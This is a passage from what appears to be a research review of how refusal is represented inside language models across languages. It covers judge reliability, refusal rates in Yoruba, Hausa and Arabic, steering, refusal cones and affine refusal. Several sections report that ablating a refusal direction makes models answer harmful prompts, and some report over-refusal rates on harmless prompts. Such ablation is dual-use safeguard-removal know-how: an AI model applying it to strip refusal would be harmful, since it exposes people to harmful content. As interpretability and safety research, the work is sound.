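Every compliance rate depends on a judge, which is usually another language model because these experiments produce thousands of replies. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English and classified them with WildGuard, an open-source safety classifier. Aziz and colleagues gave the original replies to GPT-4o-mini and told it to count a reply as a refusal only if it clearly declined and provided none of the requested content. Garbled or irrelevant text did not count.

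Aziz and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human annotations of 600 replies, 100 from each of six low-resource languages. The judge and the annotators agreed on 92.5 per cent of the replies, labelling 114 as refusals and 441 as non-refusals. The judge labelled 32 replies as refusals that the annotators considered non-refusals, and missed 13 that the annotators considered refusals.

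Agreement of 92.5 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because refusals are uncommon in the sample. A judge that never reported a refusal would have agreed with the annotators on 79 per cent of the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both parties assigned their labels at random, at the rates they actually used. Here *p*ₑ is 0.648, so *κ* = (0.925 − 0.648)/0.352 = 0.787. Kappa ranged from 0.63 in Burmese to 0.925 in Swahili, and was 0.75 in Yoruba.

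The annotators saw a machine translation of each reply beside the original, so a bad translation could have misled them. Native speakers give a better reference. In *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of each of six African languages labelled replies to harmful prompts as refused, jailbroken (giving the harmful content) or deflected. A deflected reply neither refuses nor gives the content, typically because the model did not understand the prompt. Three strong language models used as judges matched the majority label for only 61 to 69 per cent of Yoruba replies.

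These figures are not directly comparable with the 91 per cent agreement that Aziz and colleagues found in Yoruba. Choosing among three labels is harder than deciding whether a reply is a refusal, and a judge that mislabelled jailbroken replies as deflected, or the reverse, could still count refusals correctly. But the low agreement means that automatic judges cannot reliably identify what replaced a refusal in Yoruba, which matters for interpreting any ablation.

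Measured refusal rates can vary between judges even in languages with far more data. For Llama-3.1-8B and harmful prompts in Korean, the refusal rate is 50.5 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Aziz and colleagues repeated the measurement with two safety classifiers and got about 57 per cent with Qwen3Guard and about 96 per cent with PolyGuard. Wang and colleagues got 71 per cent with WildGuard for the same model and prompts. Part of the spread may come from replies that begin with a warning and then answer, which judges classify differently.

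The choice of judge also changes which languages look exceptional. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama's compliance rate is 43 per cent in Japanese and 49.5 per cent in Korean. Both rates fall in the gap between Yoruba and the other languages in the WildGuard results. Whether Korean counts as safety-aligned in Llama therefore depends partly on the judge.

### Refusals in Yoruba that may not be about harm

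Two studies used the same test set, PolyRefuse, to measure how often Qwen2.5-7B refuses harmful prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues report 74 per cent compliance, which implies 26 per cent refusal. Aziz and colleagues found 43.5 per cent refusal. The difference is about 100 of the 572 replies.

Aziz and colleagues also tested 500 harmless prompts in Yoruba, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 39.8 per cent of them. They measure selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. The model's selectivity is 89.1 percentage points in English (89.5 − 0.4) and 3.7 points in Yoruba, with a rough 95 per cent interval of −2 to 10 for Yoruba. Because that interval includes zero, it is not clear that the model refuses harmful requests in Yoruba more often than harmless ones.

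Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, do not explain the refusals of harmless prompts unless they are far more common on Qwen's Yoruba replies than elsewhere. In the human audit, the judge identified 90 per cent of refusals and wrongly labelled 7 per cent of other replies as refusals. Correcting for these rates changes the Yoruba refusal rates only slightly, to about 44 per cent for harmful prompts and 40 per cent for harmless ones.

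A more likely explanation is that many of the apparent refusals are failures to understand. A model that cannot understand a prompt may say it cannot help, whatever the prompt asks for. On a multilingual version of MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.9 per cent in Yoruba, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This result is not decisive, because Gemma-2-9B scored only 23 per cent in Yoruba and still had a selectivity of 36 points. A more direct check would be to read the replies to harmless prompts, or to ask the model to explain each prompt in English.

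If most of Qwen's refusals in Yoruba have nothing to do with harm, a rise in compliance after ablating the direction would not show that a safety mechanism had transferred. The ablation might make the model less likely to decline any request. A researcher could test this by measuring how often the model refuses harmless Yoruba prompts before and after the ablation. If that rate fell as much as the refusal rate for harmful prompts, the direction would be affecting refusals in general.

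Researchers should report selectivity together with the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, because models can have a selectivity near zero for different reasons. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B refuses only 4.4 per cent of harmful prompts and 5.4 per cent of harmless ones, whereas in Yoruba it refuses about two fifths of both.

### When studies of the same model disagree

Published refusal rates for Qwen2.5-7B vary even more when other African languages and other definitions of refusal are included. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested it on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. A Gemini model judged each reply safe or unsafe, and they counted every safe reply as a refusal. This gave a refusal rate of 100 per cent, but the Gemini model also rated 96 per cent of these replies as low-quality text. They conclude that the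 apparent safety mostly reflects Qwen's weak Hausa.

The table below compares Qwen2.5-7B's refusal of harmful prompts in four studies. The 14-language and 23-language studies used the same prompts, and the other two used their own.

| Language | Wang and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues | *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* | Lemofouet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
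| Arabic | 84% | 83% | 11% | not tested |
| Yoruba | 26% | 44% | 1% | not tested |
| Hausa | not tested | not tested | 4% | 100% |

Different definitions of refusal probably account for most of the gap between 4 and 100 per cent in Hausa. If the model produces mainly poor text, few of its responses will be explicit refusals, but many will count as refusals under a definition that includes any harmless response. Neither figure is good evidence of whether the model recognises harmful requests in Hausa.

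The disagreement in Arabic is more surprising because Qwen2.5-7B handles Arabic well, and WildGuard and GPT-4o-mini almost agree in that language. Different prompts could explain part of it. The African-language study also strongly penalised repeated words when generating replies, which can distort text and make a normal refusal harder to recognise. Whatever the cause, the study's baselines need to be confirmed before anyone relies on them.

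### Steering in African languages

The same African-language study reports that steering fails where the baseline refusal rate is below 15 or above 60 per cent. Its method extracts a direction from English prompts and raises an activation's component along that direction to a chosen minimum if it is lower. Ordinary activation addition instead moves every activation by the same amount.

The study attributes the lower threshold to ceiling effects, but this makes little sense, because a low refusal rate leaves little room for ablation to raise compliance but plenty of room for steering to raise refusal. The study's results for Qwen2.5-7B also contradict the threshold, as the table below shows. The last two columns, calculated from the reported rates at the strongest setting, give the rise in refusal as a share of the largest possible rise, and selectivity after steering.

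| Language | Harmful refused before | Harmful refused after | Harmless refused after | Share of possible rise | Selectivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% | 0.49 | 50 points |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% | 0.50 | 45 points |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% | 0.35 | 12 points |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% | 0.53 | 5 points |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% | 0.11 | 1 point |

Igala and Hausa start far below the supposed threshold, yet refusal rises by about half of the possible increase, as it does in Igbo. Hausa has the best result on the study's main measure, the raw difference in refusal rates. But after steering, the model also refuses half of the harmless prompts in Hausa, so the intervention mainly makes it refuse more of everything. The model refuses harmful prompts much more often than harmless ones only in Igbo and Igala. The harmless figures come from 50 prompts per language,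 so differences of a few points mean little.

Choosing the strength that produces the most refusals can also miss the most selective setting. In Hausa, a setting less than half as strong raised refusal of harmful prompts to only 26 per cent, with 12 per cent of harmless prompts refused. Selectivity, the difference between these rates, was 14 points, compared with 5 at full strength.

After steering, Llama-3-8B refused between 96 and 100 per cent of harmless prompts, which makes its high refusal rates on harmful prompts meaningless. Some of the reported gains are also inconsistent with the listed baselines. In Igbo, a baseline of 30 per cent and a gain of 80 percentage points would give a refusal rate of 110 per cent. The study's two steering methods must therefore have different baselines, which undermines any threshold based on them.

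The upper threshold of 60 per cent has even less support. The only listed baseline above it is for Arabic in Llama-3-8B, at 90 per cent. Steering also reduced refusal in Arabic in Qwen2.5-7B, from a baseline of 11 per cent to 1 per cent, so a high baseline cannot explain every failure. The study attributes the failures in Arabic to the model representing safety in a different region in that language. But Wang and colleagues found that adding the English direction worked about as well in Arabic as in most other languages, so the failure may be specific to the study's steering method or to how it counted refusals.

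In a manual audit of 128 replies, most of the apparent refusals after steering in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were statements of uncertainty about the language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 92 per cent of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84 per cent in Igala were real. A single annotator did the audit, but the difference suggests that the direction transfers more convincingly to these languages in the larger model.

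The study also measures "refusal centroid drift", defined as one minus the cosine similarity between the average activations for harmful prompts in English and in another language. Because the averages cover only harmful prompts, the drift reflects every difference between the two languages as well as any difference in refusal. A high drift, such as 0.95 for Yoruba, is therefore weak evidence that refusal differs. *LSR*, an earlier benchmark by the same author (Faruna, 2026), used the same name for how much less a model refuses outside English. Both papers report 0.55 for Igala, but the value in *LSR* describes the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the later one describes the activations of Llama-3-8B.

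### Controls for a transfer test

A transfer experiment needs a comparison with directions that should have no effect. Wang and colleagues removed two unselected candidate directions, but only in English. Removing them lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.5 to about 66 per cent, while removing the selected direction lowered it only to 68. Experiments need the same comparison in each target language, where a model's abilities may be easier to damage.

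Random directions are too weak a control by themselves. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, removing one takes away on average only 1/3,584 of an activation's squared length, so it will almost never change a reply. A stricter control is to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer and token position, so that the resulting directions come from the same data and the same selection process. If removing these directions also raised refusal in Bashkir, the negative effects in Ivanova's table would be a side effect of ablation rather than specific to the Bashkir direction.

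The measurement must include harmless prompts both before and after the intervention, and the type of prompt affects the result. Akinode and colleagues used harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, and GPT-5.2 refused 72 per cent of them even in English. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.4 per cent of the everyday English instructions that Aziz and colleagues used. Comparing selectivity between languages therefore requires the same kind of harmless prompt in each language.

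A coherence check shows what a model produces instead of refusals. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated replies to harmful prompts in Yoruba. They found that Qwen3-32B refused 1 per cent of the prompts, gave harmful content in 1 per cent, and showed any understanding of the prompt in only 8 per cent of its replies. The fourteen-language study's counting method would give the model a compliance rate of 99 per cent.

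Comprehension ratings also need care. The same annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English prompts, and it refused 47 per cent of them. They may have counted its short refusals as failures to understand, although they did not do this for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which refused 69 per cent and scored 98 per cent for comprehension. Ratings are easier to interpret on harmless prompts, which a model has no reason to refuse.

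Ivanova's results for Belarusian are a convincing case of transfer. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance from 25 to almost 100 per cent and the share of replies counted as successful attacks from 16 to 91 per cent. Both rose by about 75 percentage points, so nearly all the lost refusals seem to have become harmful answers rather than garbled text.

Studies should report confidence intervals for both the baseline and the normalised effect, calculated from paired replies to the same prompts before and after ablation. Ablating the Tajik direction left the number of refusals in Tajik at about 46. The ablation had no effect on refusal if the model refused the same 46 prompts both times, but if it refused 46 different ones, the ablation changed 92 replies with no net effect. Reporting how many replies changed from refusal to non-refusal, and how many changed the other way, would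 distinguish these cases.

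## Testing for several refusal directions and for cones

Testing claim 6, that no other direction or mechanism controls refusal, requires searching for other directions, because transfer experiments cannot settle it. Wollschläger and colleagues searched seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and found sets of directions that control refusal. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms control refusal, but a model with only one mechanism could produce much of their evidence.

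### Finding a direction by gradient descent

A difference in means comes from activations alone, so a researcher learns only afterwards whether it controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues started instead from what a refusal direction has to do, and searched for vectors that do it. They required two properties:

- **Monotonic scaling:** the more of the direction a researcher adds to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse.
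- **Surgical ablation:** removing the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts it had refused, and leaves its behaviour on harmless prompts unchanged.

These are claims 1 and 2 with an extra condition on side effects. The researchers turned them into a loss, a number that is low when a vector has both properties:

loss = *w*₁ × removal term + *w*₂ × addition term + *w*₃ × retain term

The removal term is low if the model, with the vector removed, is likely to give a prepared answer to a harmful prompt. The addition term is low if the model, with the vector added, is likely to give a prepared refusal to a harmless prompt. The retain term is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without the vector removed. Gradient descent starts from a random vector and adjusts it in small steps that lower the loss, while the model stays fixed.

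Removing the resulting directions stopped refusal about as well as removing differences in means. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how far the replies fulfilled harmful requests, Gemma-2-9B scored 76.8 with the learned direction removed and 79.1 with the difference in means removed. Llama-3-8B scored 80.3 and 79.7. Removing the learned directions did less damage, however. It lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 4.4 points, compared with 8.3 for the difference in means.

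Both the removal term and the addition term mattered. When the researchers trained a direction for Llama-3-8B with the addition term but without the removal term, removing that direction gave a score of only about 20. Adding a direction can therefore cause refusal even if refusal doesn't depend on that direction, which is a reason to test claims 1 and 2 separately in every language.

Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target replies by running the model with its difference-in-means direction removed or added. Gradient descent therefore optimized vectors to reproduce the effects of a direction already known. They acknowledge that using the same target replies for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

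### Refusal cones

To find sets of directions, the researchers extended the search to several vectors at once. They looked for an orthonormal basis *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, meaning vectors of length one at right angles to each other, such that every combination

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with no *λ* negative and at least one positive,

has the two properties. Such a set is a refusal cone. With two basis vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is one of the eight corners that three perpendicular planes cut out of space. The coefficients cannot be negative because adding the reverse of a refusal direction would make refusal less likely.

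At each training step, the procedure computed the loss for the basis vectors and for random directions from the cone, then made the basis vectors perpendicular again. To test a finished cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and removed each from the model in turn.

Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in every model. But the weakest of the sampled directions became much less effective as the dimension grew, with a marked decline at five dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. By the strict definition, a set that contains directions with little effect is not a refusal cone, so "up to five" depends on how many weak directions one tolerates. The decline was slower in larger Qwen models, which they tentatively attribute to those models' longer activation vectors. Adding directions was easier than removing them, and nearly all the sampled directions caused refusal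 when added, even in the high-dimensional cones.

Different directions in a cone also seemed to work on different prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, choosing the best of a few sampled directions for each prompt worked better than choosing the best of the same number of randomly sampled replies under a single direction. The advantage disappeared with larger samples, so this is modest evidence that the directions have complementary effects.

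### How a single mechanism can produce a cone

The toy model from the first section refuses whenever the components *a* and *b* add up to more than a threshold, which is 3 in this example. Harmful prompts are at (2, 2) and harmless ones are at (0, 0).

Let *u* = (*u*₁, *u*₂) be any direction of length one with no negative entry. Removing it from a harmful prompt leaves a sum of

4 − 2(*u*₁ + *u*₂)²

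Because *u*₁² + *u*₂² = 1, the squared bracket lies between 1 and 2, and the remaining sum lies between 0 and 2. This is always below 3, so removing any direction in the quarter-plane stops refusal. For example, removing (1, 0) leaves 2, removing (0.6, 0.8) leaves 0.08, and removing the diagonal leaves 0. Adding four units of any direction in the quarter-plane to a harmless prompt raises its sum to at least 4 and causes refusal. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone but only one mechanism.

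The same calculation predicts that the cone weakens at its edges. Suppose the harmful prompt's total of 4 is spread evenly over *n* entries, and the model refuses whenever the remaining total is above 3. Removing one basis vector leaves 4(1 − 1/*n*), which is 2 for two dimensions, 2.67 for three, 3 for four and 3.2 for five. At five dimensions, removing a basis vector no longer stops refusal, but removing the direction in the middle of the cone still reduces the total to zero. Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same pattern and note that the basis vectors, which form the cone's boundary, tend to fail first.

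The calculation also predicts that a basis vector has more of the middle direction's effect when added (1/√*n*) than when removed (1/*n*). For five dimensions, that is about 45 per cent when added and 20 per cent when removed.

An *n*-dimensional refusal cone can exist without *n* separate signals. In a space with thousands of dimensions, five perpendicular axes can be placed symmetrically around any single direction. These axes form a refusal cone if losing a fifth of the signal along that direction is enough to stop refusal. Researchers could check this by building such a cone around the difference-in-means direction, with the other dimensions chosen at random. If its directions stopped refusal as often as those of a trained cone, the trained cone would not be evidence of additional structure.

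### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions may not belong to separate mechanisms. Removing one direction from an activation leaves its component along the other unchanged, but later layers compute from the altered activation, so the other component can change there. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

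They therefore proposed a stricter condition, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. To find such directions, they added a fourth loss term that penalises squared changes in these cosines on harmful prompts. They applied the penalty only to the first 90 per cent of the layers because applying it closer to the output constrained the model's replies too much.

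With this penalty, the researchers found several refusal directions in each model. Each direction was nearly independent of the difference in means and of the directions found before it. Later directions had weaker effects, but these were still much stronger than the effects of random vectors. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best.

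Wollschläger and colleagues also removed several independent directions together in Gemma-2-2B. The more directions they removed, the more often the model answered harmful prompts. Removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means, though further directions added little. Removing several differences in means from different layers was no better than removing one. They take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

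The independence condition excludes some single-mechanism explanations. If an early harmfulness direction feeds a later refusal direction, removing the first weakens the second, so the pair fails the condition. The condition also excludes the toy cone, where the difference in means lies along the diagonal and any direction independent of it must be perpendicular to it. Harmful prompts at (2, 2) have no component along the perpendicular direction (1, −1), so removing that direction has no effect.

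A small change to the toy model gets past the condition, however. Keep the rule and the harmful prompts, but move the harmless prompts from (0, 0) to (0, 2), so that *b* is 2 for every prompt. The difference in means is now (2, 0), which points along *a*. Removing *a* from a harmful prompt leaves a sum of 2 and stops refusal, and so does removing *b*. Adding four units along either to a harmless prompt causes refusal. Neither removal changes the component along the other direction. (The cosines change slightly because the activation gets shorter, but with thousands of other entries the change would be negligible.)

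In this model, *b* is an independent refusal direction that contains no information about harm. It adds the same amount to every prompt's sum, bringing it closer to the threshold. If there were more constants like *b*, removing several would lower the sum further than removing one, and so would stop refusal on more prompts, as in Gemma-2-2B.

One could identify such constants by comparing the components of harmful and harmless prompts along each independent direction. If the components are the same, the direction affects refusal but does not help determine which prompts the model refuses. Many directions control refusal in English, so the experiments show that claim 6 is false for directions, but until someone reports this comparison, they do not show that it is false for mechanisms.

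### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, and different reasons might involve different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, and cover requests it cannot carry out and "humanising" requests that treat it as a person. Two concern requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer, and the last covers harmless prompts that sound harmful.

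In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reached 0.92 between hate speech and crime, and was −0.06 between incomplete requests and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Sampling noise does not explain these differences. When the researchers re-estimated a direction from another 32 refused and 32 answered prompts of the same kind, the estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99. Some of the prompt pools were so small that the samples must have overlapped, but the larger pools gave similar figures.

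Steering along any of the eleven directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At the strength the researchers chose for Gemma, the model refused 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts that called for refusal and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because all vectors strong enough to make a model refuse everything will look the same. At 60 per cent of that strength, the crime direction made the model refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47 per cent of them. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths.

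The directions also changed the models' stated reasons for refusing. Under the humanising direction, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI, while Llama-3-8B's most often cited safety. The link between direction and wording therefore varies in strength between models.

Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one. Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts and measured how often the models still refused. The table below shows the results for the four kinds of refusal that are not about safety, with 47 prompts for each.

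| Kind of request | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanising | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Unsupported | 45% | 38% | 28% |

The researchers put the remaining refusal at roughly 30 to 50 per cent, though three of the twelve values are below 29 per cent for Qwen and one is 11 per cent for Llama. Only the Gemma figures have a clear baseline, because the researchers selected prompts that Gemma had refused and reused them for the other models. In Gemma, refusal of hate speech, crime and inappropriate requests fell to zero. More than a third of its other refusals remained, so they seem to depend partly on something the safety direction does not capture.

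The other removal results are harder to interpret. For most of the eleven directions in Gemma, removing the direction changed fewer than 5 per cent of refusals in a mixed pool of refused prompts. Removing the direction for incomplete requests changed none. Adding these directions causes refusal, but they are not refusal directions by the standard of Wollschläger and colleagues.

The cause may be how the direction was extracted. Two directions extracted from different selections of 32 harmful prompts in the same safety collection changed very different shares of Gemma's refusals, 2 per cent and 76 per cent. In Qwen-7B-Chat, five samples from one mixture of all eleven kinds gave directions that changed between 17 and 64 per cent of refusals. If the choice of prompts matters this much in English, a single poor result in Bashkir or Yoruba is weak evidence about how refusal works in that language.

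Joad and colleagues also computed two directions from refused and answered prompts, one using harmful prompts and the other using harmless ones. If both directions capture the model's decision to refuse, they should be nearly parallel, but their cosine was only about 0.28. Noise accounts for little of the gap, because repeated estimates of the same direction had cosines of 0.86 for one and 0.77 for the other. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds a difference between the two kinds of refusal, reporting that refusals of harmless prompts vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

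### Shared and specialised features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have similar effects. These networks learn to rebuild an activation from a large set of components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones.

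They found a large core of shared features. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 of the top 1,000 features for each kind were common to all eleven. A smaller number appeared for only one or a few kinds and corresponded to particular topics or styles, such as requests to transcribe audio. Steering along an average of the top ten features for any one kind raised refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, as steering along the ordinary directions had.

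The overlap of 893 in 1,000 probably overstates how much is shared. Only a few features are active on any one prompt, so the lists of 1,000 may include many that were never active and ended up in every list because they tied. Most of the kinds also drew on the same pool of harmless prompts. Comparing the ten strongest features for each kind would be fairer. Comparing languages would add another problem, because a feature's meaning may change with the language.

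### Secondary directions from safety training

Finding a cone reveals little about what its individual directions represent. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreak prompts. They fitted the linear map that best turned its activations before fine-tuning into those after, then split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

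In the first ten layers, a single direction accounted for almost all of the change. The number needed then rose and peaked around layer 20. The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 left the model unable to refuse. The smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or role-play. Removing one of these at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing prompts made by one jailbreak method but did not affect its refusal of other jailbreaks.

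Removing the smaller direction affected some prompts and not others, which is better evidence for distinct components than finding a cone. But the components may not be separate routes to refusal. Pan and colleagues traced influences between layers and found that the smaller directions strengthen or weaken the largest one. Many inputs would then feed a single late direction. A component that matters only for Thai prompts could likewise strengthen or weaken a shared refusal direction, and removing only the shared direction would not reveal it.

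The wording of refusals in the training data may also affect how many dimensions refusal occupies. In a case study of a one-billion-parameter model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links refusals that all begin alike to a concentrated, low-dimensional structure. More varied openings could spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove. The number of dimensions could therefore differ between two languages just because the training refusals were more formulaic in one of them.

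### Measuring the angle between subspaces

None of these studies was designed to compare languages, and nobody appears to have published refusal cones fitted separately in each language. Wang et al. and Ivanova compared one direction per language. Other researchers have built a ten-dimensional subspace from several languages together rather than fitting one for each.

Principal angles are the usual way to compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Suppose the English subspace has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the Thai subspace has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). They share one direction, so the first angle is 0 degrees. The cosine of the second is 0.6, so it is about 53 degrees.

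The average squared cosine summarises the overlap in one number, here (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives *k*/*d* as the value expected by chance for two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space. In the example, *k* = 2 and *d* = 3, so the chance value is 0.67 and the overlap is barely above it. For five-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with 3,584 entries, the chance value is only 0.0014, though it is higher if activations vary along few dimensions.

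In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) ran the closest thing to a multilingual cone test. They translated 385 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts into 17 languages and studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted one five-dimensional cone per model, mainly to English activations, with an extra term favouring directions that also worked in the other languages. For each basis vector, they measured the margin, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along that vector.

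For Qwen2.5-7B, the first basis vector had a margin of 9.7 in English and an average of 5.3 in the other languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding margins were 2.8 and 0.75. The other four vectors had margins close to zero or negative outside English. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages.

The method makes this result likely regardless of how refusal works. If the margin is the gap between the two averages, it equals the dot product of the basis vector with the difference in means. For example, if the difference in means is (3, 4), a basis that starts with (0.6, 0.8) has margins of 5 and 0, while the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1) has margins of 3 and 4. The number of large margins therefore depends on how the basis is rotated, and Ifebi and colleagues started theirs from the English refusal direction, which accounts for most of the available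 margin. They also did not add or remove any of the five directions, so the margins do not show whether any of them controls refusal.

In the same models, they measured the first principal angle between each language's harmfulness subspace and the English one. It was 40 to 65 degrees for languages with the most training data and 85 to 90 degrees for those with the least, such as Yoruba and Guaraní. The angles for the languages with the least data are close to chance. Those for the languages with the most data are hard to interpret because there is no English-to-English comparison, and two estimates of the same direction were 60 degrees apart in the illustrative calculation of sampling noise above.

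### A cone test across languages

A proper test would fit a cone in each language and compare the differences between languages with the differences between repeated fits in one language. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) provides a partial template. It fits an eight-dimensional subspace in each of two languages, for answers to questions instead of refusals, and averages the cosines of the principal angles. For refusal, the test could proceed as follows:

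1. Divide the prompts into halves A and B, as in the split-half check for single directions.
2. Collect target refusals and answers that the model produced in each language without intervention. Targets produced with the English direction would bias every cone towards English.
3. In each language, fit a cone to half A and another to half B, from several random starting points.
4. Sample directions from each cone, and check on new prompts that removing them stops refusal and adding them causes it in their own language.
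5. Measure the principal angles between English A and Thai B, and compare them with those between English A and English B and between Thai A and Thai B.
6. Add and remove the sampled directions in every other language, with harmless prompts and shuffled labels as controls.

The repeated fits matter because a cone around a single direction has arbitrary edges. If refusal depends on one read-out, two five-dimensional cones fitted to English will share the middle direction and little else. An English cone and a Thai cone would also share only one dimension, and a researcher who had not compared two English cones might mistake the other four for language-specific mechanisms. The table below shows what three simple accounts predict for five-dimensional cones.

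| Account of refusal | Angles between fits in one language | Angles between languages | Directions applied in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One read-out shared by all languages | One small, four large | One small, four large | Nearly all work |
| Five signals shared by all languages | All small | All small | Nearly all work |
| One shared signal and four local ones | All small | One small, four large | Only those with a large shared part work |

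Real results would be less tidy, but researchers can measure two differences between the first and third rows. The behavioural test in step 6 is also necessary because principal angles do not depend on the signs of the basis vectors. A cone with the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another with the basis (1, 0) and (0, −1) lie in the same plane, so both angles are zero. Yet adding (0, −1) to English prompts might make refusal less likely. Researchers cannot detect this by removing directions, since removing a direction and removing its reverse are the same operation.

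The dimension of a cone is a poor basis for comparing languages. In the toy model with a threshold of 3, a harmful prompt with a total of 6 supports a cone of two dimensions, a total of 4 supports four dimensions, and a total of 3.3 supports eleven. The closer a prompt is to the threshold, the smaller the share of its signal that must be removed to stop the refusal. A language in which the model only just refuses could therefore seem to have a richer refusal structure than English, when its refusals are just weaker.

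Choosing a layer for cones requires as much care as choosing one for single directions. The addition term in the loss acts at one layer, so fitting cones at several layers in every language would avoid favouring English.

Data is the main practical obstacle. Wollschläger and colleagues trained on 1,184 harmful prompts. A researcher would need to start with about 2,750 harmful prompts in Yoruba for Gemma-2-9B, and about 14,800 in Tajik for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to get that many refused prompts for one half. The test is feasible now in languages such as German, Chinese and Thai, where these models refuse most harmful prompts. In Yoruba or Tajik, it probably won't be feasible until models refuse more reliably.

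## Testing for offsets, thresholds and nonlinear structure

Even if the same single direction controls refusal in all languages, prompts in different languages may sit at different positions along it. Comparing directions or cones cannot reveal this, because a shift that affects harmful and harmless prompts equally cancels out of a difference in means.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's score, its component along the shared direction, is above 4. Harmless English prompts score 1 and harmful ones score 6. In a second language, harmless prompts score 0 and harmful ones score 3. The scores separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in both languages, but the model refuses harmful prompts only in English.

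Harmful prompts score 3 points lower in the second language than in English. The language's offset accounts for 1 point, because its harmless prompts also score 1 point lower, and a smaller gap between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for the other 2. The offset alone would leave harmful prompts at 5, and the model would still refuse them. The smaller gap alone would put them at 4, exactly on the threshold. Researchers therefore need to report the harmful and harmless averages for each language, as well as the difference between them.

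A threshold of 2 would work in both languages. But any threshold between 1 and 6 works in English, so safety training in English gives no reason to expect a threshold below 3. Adding 2 units to every prompt's score in the second language would also solve the problem, because harmful prompts would then score 5 and harmless ones 2.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) gives some reason to expect offsets in real models. It reports that in LLaMA3-8B, activations from different languages occupy separate regions in the early layers, converge in the middle layers and separate again at the end. Japanese and Korean did not fully converge, and they are also the two languages in which Llama-3.1-8B refused the fewest harmful prompts (57 and 50.5 per cent) among the 17 high- and medium-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested. The match is suggestive, but it rests on two languages and two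 slightly different models.

### Refusal as an affine function

A linear function of an activation is zero when the activation is zero, but an affine function adds a constant, so it need not be. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that directional ablation assumes without justification that a component of zero along the refusal direction means no refusal. Typical activations can be far from zero, and harmless prompts need not have a zero component along that direction.

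They propose using the harmless average *ν* as a reference point:

*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*) *u* + (*u* · *ν*) *u*

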